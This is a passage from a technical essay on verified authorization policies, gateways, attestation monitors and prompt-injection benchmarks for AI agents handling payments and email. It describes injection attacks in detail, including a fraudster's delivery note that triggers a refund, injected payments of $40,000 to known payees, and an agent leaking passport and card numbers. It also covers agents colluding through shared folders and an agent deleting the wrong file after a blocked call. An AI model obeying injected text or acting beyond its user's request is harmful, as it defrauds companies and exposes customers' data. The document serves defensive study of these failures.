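A decision point can apply a correct rule to a false attribute and allow exactly what the rule was meant to stop. The solver proved something about the field `approved`, and the company cares about what the manager did:

```
proved:   an allowed refund above $200 has approved = true
needed:   approved = true only if a manager approved this refund
wanted:   an allowed refund above $200 has a manager's approval
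```

The third statement follows from the first two, but the solver can't prove the second. The second depends on who can write to the approval record, whether each approval names a specific order and amount, and how quickly the withdrawal of an approval takes effect.

A solver can at least identify the attributes that matter. For each one, the engineer searches for a request whose decision changes when only that attribute changes:

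```
allow(r with approved = true) and not allow(r with approved = false)
```

Under the repaired policy, this search finds a large refund on an unfrozen order. The same search for `same_region`, limited to refunds, finds nothing, because neither P1 nor P2 uses the region. An error in the region data can therefore expose an order to the wrong employee but can't release a payment. A false "approved" or a false "not frozen" can allow a refund, whereas the opposite errors only block one.

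Device state is less reliable than most company records because it often comes from the device itself. An attacker who controls a laptop may be able to make it report that its patches are current. Even an accurate report goes out of date, so a rule can require one from, say, the last five minutes. The solver can prove that the policy enforces this limit, but not that the report was accurate.

Some products combine many such signals into a trust score, and a policy then allows requests that score above a threshold. The solver treats the score as just a number. It can prove that the policy refuses every request that scores below 0.85, but a request from a stolen laptop that scores 0.9 will still get through.

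### Signed evidence of what an agent did

Attestation replaces a program's unsupported claims about itself with signed evidence from a component that the program doesn't control. It has traditionally covered a machine's state, such as which software the machine started. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the behaviour of AI agents on shared supercomputers, where a hijacked agent holds a legitimate user's credentials.

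AEGIS attaches probes to the operating system's kernel to record when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to other machines and starts programs. Once a second, AEGIS signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with a profile of permitted behaviour for that job. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one agent might leave confidential data in a shared folder for another to send out. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to files, suspends it or ends it.

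Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left by another job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. None of the four simpler defences tested caught more than two of the attacks. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and the developers wrote both the attacks and the defence.

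Half a second is fast for a monitor, but a bank may already have accepted a refund by then. In the trials, the agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, and 50 bytes is enough for a password or a card number. For a payment system, attestation is therefore more useful as an input to the next decision than as a replacement for the gateway. For example, a rule could forbid refunds by any agent with a recent violation.

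The signature shows where the evidence came from and that nobody has altered it since, but the profile could still be wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a profile omits a resource or sets a boundary too generously, actions in that gap don't count as violations.

### Cryptographic proofs of authorization

Sometimes a service needs to know that a request satisfies a policy without seeing the private facts behind it. A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible: it convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define such a proof for a single request. It has to establish four things together:

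```
the agent knows the secret behind its public identifier
and the request matches the published fingerprint of the request
and the context matches the published fingerprint of the context
and the policy allows the request, given the agent's private attributes
```

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the original. The proof is also tied to a version of the policy, a time and a number that the gateway accepts only once. An attacker who intercepts a proof for a $150 refund can't use it for another agent, a larger amount or a second payment.

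The policy version addresses the mistake of verifying one version of a policy and deploying another. A company can prevent this without zero-knowledge proofs by storing the hash of the policy that the solver checked and having the decision point refuse to load any policy with a different hash.

The four conditions don't require anyone else to have confirmed the private attributes, so an agent could claim to belong to a manager and produce a valid proof from that claim. A working system would also need the proof to include a check of a signature from whoever keeps the records. The signature would show only what the record contained.

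The prototype covers part of this design. It doesn't yet bind the context or publish the policy version, and no outside expert has audited it. It took 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 to check one, including software startup, and each proof was 805 bytes. These times are short enough for an agent that waits seconds for its language model.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández are clear about a limit that applies to every form of authorization. A valid proof shows that the policy allows the request described in it, and the system may then execute a different one:

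```
policy allows the authorized request
does not imply
executed request = authorized request
```

A gateway might check a refund of 150 dollars and then pass only the number 150 to a payment service that expects euros. Circumstances can also change between the check and the payment, for example if the fraud team freezes the order. The simplest protection against the first problem is for the gateway to forward exactly the data it evaluated, including the currency. For the second, the payment service can check for a freeze again in the same database transaction that releases the money. Where the executing system belongs to someone else, the paper suggests signed receipts or attestation, but it treats the general problem as open.

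### Language models as the decision point

So far, the language model has been on one side of the gateway and the policy on the other. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, put language models into the decision point itself. Their system has an orchestrating agent and eight specialists. Three core agents examine identity, certificates and threats, and any of them can refuse a request outright. If none does, up to five supporting agents examine matters such as the device's condition and the access policy. Each agent retrieves the five written rules that seem most relevant, then returns a trust score `s` and its confidence `c`, both between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines them:

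```
T = (c1*s1 + c2*s2 + ... + cn*sn) / (c1 + c2 + ... + cn)

allow if T is at least the threshold for the requested zone
```

In one of the paper's examples, a military drone requests write access to a shared data store, and the threshold for access is 0.85. Four agents each return a score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so T is 1.0 and the drone gets access. If the agent that checks the drone's software had returned 0.3 with the same confidence of 0.70, T would be 2.81 / 3.30, or about 0.851, and the drone would still get access. A company might want a rule that no device with such a low score may write to the store. A separate minimum for each score could guarantee this, but an average can't.

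Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 artificial requests, half of which it was supposed to allow. They also expressed the same policies as ordinary if-then rules.

| | Language-model agents | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests allowed | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Time per decision | 46 to 134 seconds | Less than 1 millisecond |

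The rules were bound to do well because the test contained only situations they described. The delays would be shorter on better hardware, since the agents shared one copy of Llama 3.1 on a machine without a graphics processor. The three wrongly allowed requests are harder to dismiss. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 variations of a forbidden request would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one through.

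Several guarantees from earlier in the chain no longer apply to such a system. The solver proved a property of the written rules, but the decision now depends on how a model interprets them, and nobody has a formula for that interpretation. Adding a forbid rule might now widen access, because it could push a more important rule out of the five that an agent retrieves. Cedar also selects rules to save time, but Cutler and colleagues proved that this never changes the decision. The same request may also get different answers on different days, though Roy and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

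The change also removes the separation that made the gateway useful against prompt injection, because the decision point now reads text, some of which an attacker may have written. Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can block access but can't grant it alone. However, all the agents run on the same model and receive details of the same request, so one well-written injection might compromise several of them. The paper doesn't test such attacks.

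Roy and colleagues prefer models because written rules can't recognise an attack that nobody anticipated, and because administrators have to write a new rule for every change. The first point is a real advantage, and a company can have it without giving up its proofs. It can require both the policy and the model to agree:

```
allow(r) = allow_policy(r) and allow_model(r)
```

The model can only narrow the policy, so the proof about large unapproved refunds still holds. But the model will sometimes refuse legitimate requests, so the company can no longer prove that the agent can complete its tasks. The delay also remains. Both drawbacks are easier to accept if the model reviews only unusual or expensive requests.

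The second point is weaker because Cedar also lets people change a written rule without changing the application's code, and a solver can compare the old and new versions before the change takes effect.

### The links and the evidence for them

For the support agent, the chain from the proof to the blocked $5,000 refund has eight links.

| Link | What must be true | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
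| Translation | The formula means the same as the policy | Torlak's proofs for the Lean version, daily random tests for the production version |
| Solver | "Unsatisfiable" is correct | Philipp's verified checkers, but not yet for the text and sets in Cedar's formulas |
| Deployment | The decision point runs the policy that the solver checked | A comparison of hashes |
| Decision point | It evaluates requests as the Lean model does | Proofs about the model, random tests of the Rust program |
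| Gateway | It forwards only allowed calls | Moon and Varshney's proof for a small framework, ordinary tests for most products |
| Complete mediation | The agent has no other route to the payment service | A sandbox and a search of the access graph, both of which can miss a route |
| Attributes | The approval and the freeze are true and current | Signed records, recent reports and attestation, but no general proof |
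| Execution | The payment service carries out the request that the gateway checked | Forwarding of the exact data and a final check in the same transaction, but no general solution across organisations |

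## What a proved policy leaves open about the agent

If every link between the proof and the payment system holds, no unapproved refund above $200 will go through. The company still doesn't know whether the agent will pay the right customers, keep their data private or tell them the truth. Those outcomes depend on which allowed requests the agent makes, and the proof doesn't cover that choice.

### The case for verifying policies

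A proof needs an exact description of a system and an exact statement of the property to be proved. For an access-control policy, the written rules are the description, and "every allowed refund above $200 has a manager's approval" is an exact property. Engineers also have an exact description of a language model, the file containing its billions of parameters, but nobody can write an exact definition of a property like "treats customers fairly." Such a definition would have to cover every text the model might read.

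The policy proof also stays valid when the company switches to another model or an attacker takes control of the current one. Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the situations their guarantees cover. Testing covers the inputs that somebody tried, and safety training covers, at best, inputs like those it used. Only a proof about every possible action covers the cases that nobody considered, and they argue that no method that works on the model itself can cover those cases. They are promoting their own approach, but attack results support them. Muruaga cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, where all 13 frontier models tested obeyed injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, over 272,000 attacks.

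Formal methods can now bound how often a model fails. Moon and Varshney describe BEAVER, which computes guaranteed bounds on how likely a model's output is to meet a constraint, such as containing no personal information. C³LLM gives confidence intervals for the risk in longer conversations, and Lumos does something similar for a chosen distribution of prompts. Such a method might show that the support agent's model proposes a forbidden refund for at most one in 1,000 emails of a certain kind. That would help estimate ordinary mistakes, which the policy proof can't do, but the estimate wouldn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't pick emails at random and will keep sending one that works.

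### A permitted refund to the wrong person

A fraudster orders a $200 coat, receives it, and then writes in the order's delivery note that the parcel never came and support must refund it. The agent reads the note and requests the refund. P1 matches and the order isn't frozen, so the gateway allows the payment. The company loses $200 even though the proof is correct and every component worked.

Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. In his example, a compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records. It used its own permission to carry out the user's request, although the user had no right to change that file.

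Checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's stops the trainee's refund but not the refund for the coat. In that case, the agent is acting for an employee who is allowed to issue such refunds, and the fraudster only wrote some text and isn't a party to the request. Li and colleagues call such an agent a "hijacked authorized agent", which passes every identity and permission check in a zero-trust network.

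*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the same thing in simulated banking tasks. One of its rules allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. No payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made an injected payment to somebody in the history. A second model did so in 11 of 140 runs. In one task, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments. The benchmark didn't count these payments as successful attacks because the money didn't go to the attacker. The support company would be more exposed, because an attacker could become a known customer by placing an order.

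### Permitted actions that leak data together

P3 doesn't restrict who receives the agent's emails, so the agent can read an order and then email the customer's address to a stranger. The company could add a rule that the recipient must be the customer on the order. The agent could still put one customer's address into an email about another customer's order, because the rule checks the recipient against the order named in the request, not the order the text came from.

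Muruaga proposes forbidding pairs of actions in the same session, but this doesn't suit this agent. It reads orders so that it can email customers about them, and a ban on emailing after reading would stop its work. Muruaga lets a declared task lift such a ban before the session starts, but that removes the protection from exactly the tasks that combine the two actions.

Checking the recipient doesn't always prevent a leak, even when the user chose the address. In one of the travel tasks that Yu and colleagues ran, the user asked the agent to email a particular person. An injected instruction then made the agent send that person the user's passport and credit-card numbers. The policy prohibited sending such details only when the user hadn't named the address, so the gateway would allow this email.

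### Text that no rule inspects

The body of an email is an argument of the tool call, like the amount of a refund, but a solver treats the body as an arbitrary string. A rule can check for a link or limit the length, but it can't detect whether an email to the right customer, about the right order, promises compensation that the company doesn't owe.

*Sapien* describes permitted sequences of calls. Of the attacks that its rules failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office tasks, depended on meaning. In one, the agent had to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wanted a rejection changed to "strong hire". The agent was supposed to write that file, so the tool and the file name were both correct.

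A second language model can check some of this text. In Sapien, a rule can use a model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker may be able to manipulate this model too, but its answer can only block calls that the other rules allow, so a wrong answer never permits a call that those rules block. On AgentDojo, these checks added between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds per task.

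Truthfulness is harder still because it depends on whether the text matches the facts. The agent can assure a customer that a refund is on its way without ever requesting one. If it misinforms the employee in its final answer, the gateway can't detect it, because that answer isn't a tool call. Over a third of the attacks that got past Sapien on AgentDojo had the same goal of making the agent output a particular sentence. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee.

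A request doesn't show whether the agent used good judgement. If one customer received a broken vase and another no longer likes the colour, the two $150 refund requests may differ only in their order numbers. If the agent ignores the broken vase, it makes no request for the gateway to examine.

A refusal can lead the agent to make a bad decision. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the user wanted file 11 deleted, but the gate wrongly blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had asked it to delete. The gate allowed this because the user's request contained the number 1 as a list number.

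### Rules for the current task

A general policy has to allow whatever the agent may need for any of its tasks. A policy for a single task can be much narrower. In *Sapien*, a language model writes one from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads anything else, so planted text can't influence it. For "settle the complaint about order A-1042", the policy might look like this in simplified form:

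```
read_order(order = A-1042), saved as o
then issue_refund(order = A-1042, amount <= o.total)
then send_email(to = o.customer_email)
```

A note in another order can no longer trigger a refund. But if A-1042 is the fraudster's order, the refund is part of the task and the policy permits it.

The method is weaker when an employee makes a vague request, such as "work through today's complaints". Sapien can leave a gap in the policy and fill it after the agent has read the complaints, but customers write them, so a fraudster's complaint becomes part of the instructions.

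Yu and colleagues found a related weakness in Progent, which also has a model write rules for each task. With Progent, 5.6% of attacks on the banking tasks succeeded, compared with 46.5% without a defence. Most of the successful attacks involved two bill-payment requests that didn't specify the recipient's account. Rules based only on these requests couldn't restrict the payment to the right recipient, so they allowed the attacker's account number.

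Writing the policy also took an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon, where a whole task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Sapien's rules can contain arbitrary Python functions, so a solver can't check them reliably, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants proofs. No person reviews a policy that exists for only one task. The company can still keep its guarantee by allowing a request only when both its own verified policy and the task policy allow it.

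### Labels that record where data came from

Tether's labels follow data from file to file, and similar labels could stop the leak between customers. Text from one customer's order would carry that customer's label, and the gateway would refuse to email it to anyone else. Labels help less with the coat refund, because the complaint is itself untrusted text and a rule against refunds based on such text would block every refund.

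Yu and colleagues use a narrower version that checks the origin of particular arguments, such as whether the user named the recipient of a message. This stops most injected actions, but it also stops legitimate ones whenever the agent has to act on something it found by reading. Agents routinely have to do this in the tasks based on Slack, a workplace chat service. The share of those tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3% even with no attack under way.

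Even a simple list of known payees can block legitimate payments. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), such a list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and completion of the banking tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Both models already resisted the attack without the gateway, so in this trial it only made the agent less useful. The trial was small, with 20 attack cases per condition.

Wei and Xiong suggest a compromise that gives each source of text one of three roles. Ordinary data can influence what the agent writes. Evidence can also settle a choice that the company left open, such as which address belongs to a customer. Only text with the authority role can change what the agent may do. The customer database would count as evidence and the delivery note as data. Because the note is stored inside the order record, the company would have to label individual fields.

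The labels also have to stay with the text when it moves between systems, but neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has a field for them. A system that receives unlabelled text has to give it the strictest label that could apply, so it refuses more often.

### Permissions and effects

A permission names a tool, such as `send_email`. An effect is something that happens when the tool runs, such as a customer's address reaching an outside company. Wei and Xiong propose writing rules about effects. Each effect consists of an action, a resource, the recipients and, where relevant, an amount. Before the agent starts, the company issues a grant that lists the acceptable effects for the task:

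```
read       order A-1042
spend      at most $150, to the card that paid for A-1042
disclose   the status of A-1042, to its customer
```

Every tool also needs a contract, a signed list of the effects that a call could have. The gateway allows a call only if all of them are in the grant:

```
allow(call) = contract(call) is a subset of the grant
```

If the mail tool starts sending copies to an advertising firm, its contract gains another disclosure and the gateway refuses the call. A permission for `send_email` would still allow the call, because the tool's name and arguments haven't changed.

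Wei and Xiong prove that nothing the agent reads can cause an effect outside the grant. Every effect appears in the contract of the call that caused it, and the gateway admits only calls whose contracts fit inside the grant. The proof requires complete mediation and contracts that omit nothing. Text can still influence which of the granted effects occur, so the fraudster can get up to $150 if the grant allows it, but no more.

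Most of the effort goes into writing the contracts and keeping them correct. For an outside service, somebody has to piece one together from documentation and observed behaviour, and a missing effect breaks the guarantee without warning. A contract that is too vague makes the gateway refuse too much. If the mail service can certify only that it "discloses something to someone", the gateway has to refuse every email. Free text also needs labels, because the contract for an email depends on what the agent put in it.

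Wei and Xiong also require fresh human approval for any grant that includes irreversible effects, such as disclosures and most payments. A support agent would need this approval for nearly every complaint, so people would again be tempted to approve requests without reading them. The proposal is still a design, and Wei and Xiong haven't measured how it performs in use.

### Trials of agents behind enforced policies

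AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these trials use, simulates a bank, a chat service, a travel site and an office. Each attacked run combines a user's task with an attacker's instruction hidden in something the agent reads. The benchmark then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

For their main trial, Yu and colleagues wrote a short plain-language policy for each setting. Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, turned each policy into three or four rules and also served as the agent.

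| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the rules | Tasks completed when not under attack, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The drop in successful attacks is large, but AgentDojo's attacks are public and the researchers wrote the policies, so a company's policy might do worse. In four of the five attacks that succeeded in the travel suite, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend something in its answer. In the fifth, the rule for calendar events checked only that the user had asked for some change, so the user's request for an email satisfied it.

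The rules also worked with a different agent, Llama 3.3 70B, reducing attack success on banking from 44.1% to zero. On Slack, the benchmark score was 10.5% because it counted attempted calls, although the gate blocked every harmful call in those runs. The score can therefore be too high as well as too low, so a company comparing products should check which calls ran.

In a trial with Llama on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the share of changes to bookings and other records that broke a rule fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. Since 117 of those runs succeeded, at least 89 must have succeeded without changing anything. The right response in many of these tasks is evidently to leave the booking alone, so an agent whose gate refuses most changes will do well on them.

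### Hand-written and generated policies

*Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) compared policies that people had checked with policies written in a single attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The agents ran on diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word, and the software enforced the policy at each step, without a gateway. An automated attacker had 100 attempts per scenario and could learn from each failure. It never beat the checked policies, and of the four settings tested, it beat the generated ones only in banking, in about 10% of scenarios.

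In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rules and used the solver Z3 to check them against fixed safety requirements. They refined the policies on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half, with four models as agents. With policies that people had reviewed, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow instructions from third parties. Without a defence, only 3.6% to 11.1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDyn. Fully automatic policies stopped attacks about equally well but blocked more of the agent's work.

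The third comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested 16 hand-written rules for the airline tasks against 10 generated ones.

| Trial | What it measured | Written or reviewed by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardei and colleagues, banking | Scenarios the attacker won | 0% | About 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDyn | Tasks completed | 60.0% | 28.3% to 53.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Tasks completed | 42.8% | 47.6% |

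Human review probably helps, but none of these trials isolates its effect. In the AgentDyn trial, the reviewed policies also went through more rounds of refinement and were written by a different model. The generated airline rules did slightly better only after automatic checks had removed or repaired the broken ones. In a separate test without those checks, 8 of 14 generated rules could not work at all.

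Policies also work poorly outside the setting they were written for. When Zhang and colleagues used their AgentDojo policy on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks, compared with 76.7% without a defence. In ActGov, a language model fills in some of the facts that the rules use, including where an argument came from, so the solver's result depends on the model reading the context correctly.

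### Trials that assume the worst

An attack can fail because the policy stopped it or because the model ignored the instruction. Two trials ruled out the second possibility. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into 609 AgentDojo runs and enforced hand-written restrictions. Every attempt to steal data failed, but 18 other attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action was the same kind of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event during a task that also had to create or change something. The other four exploited reading followed by deleting, a combination the policy's author had left out.

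*Sapien* used a stricter test, checking whether its generated policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Across four models, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the 949 AgentDojo attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of permitted tools. The agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy.

In the full test on Toolathlon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the policies ruled out only 65% of 212 attacks, and the list of tools ruled out 32%. The attackers' goals there involved tools and data that the task itself needed, as the coat refund does, so this result is a better guide for the support company.

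### Firm assurance or false confidence

There is a good case for policy proofs, because only the proof completely rules out a large unapproved refund. Model training, prompt warnings and detectors all reduce the number of successful attacks, but an attacker who can try thousands of times needs only one success.

Critics can answer that people take "verified" to describe the agent. Oracle, which presents a design for policy verification, warns that such verification doesn't prove the model or the whole agentic system correct, and that the result depends on how much the rules cover and whether the facts are accurate. Vendors are seldom so careful in their headlines. Even a correct result can mislead. In the banking trial, the reported attack success rate with Llama was zero, but in those same runs the agent sent over $41,000 on an attacker's instructions.

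The supporters are right about losses that a rule can prevent by limiting requests. The proof provides no assurance about other losses. A company that treats it as a general certificate of safety may be worse off than one that knows it has no such certificate. A company can guard against this mistake by working out the worst outcome that the policy still allows. Under the repaired policy, that includes an undeserved $200 refund on every unfrozen order. With 10,000 such orders, the agent could pay out $2 million even if a history-dependent rule capped each order at $200. A manager who sees that figure is likely to ask for a limit across all orders and a review of a sample of the small refunds.

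The proof can make that review less work, since reviewers don't have to look for large unapproved payments and can use the time to read the agent's emails. Nobody appears to have studied whether companies use the time that way or simply review less.
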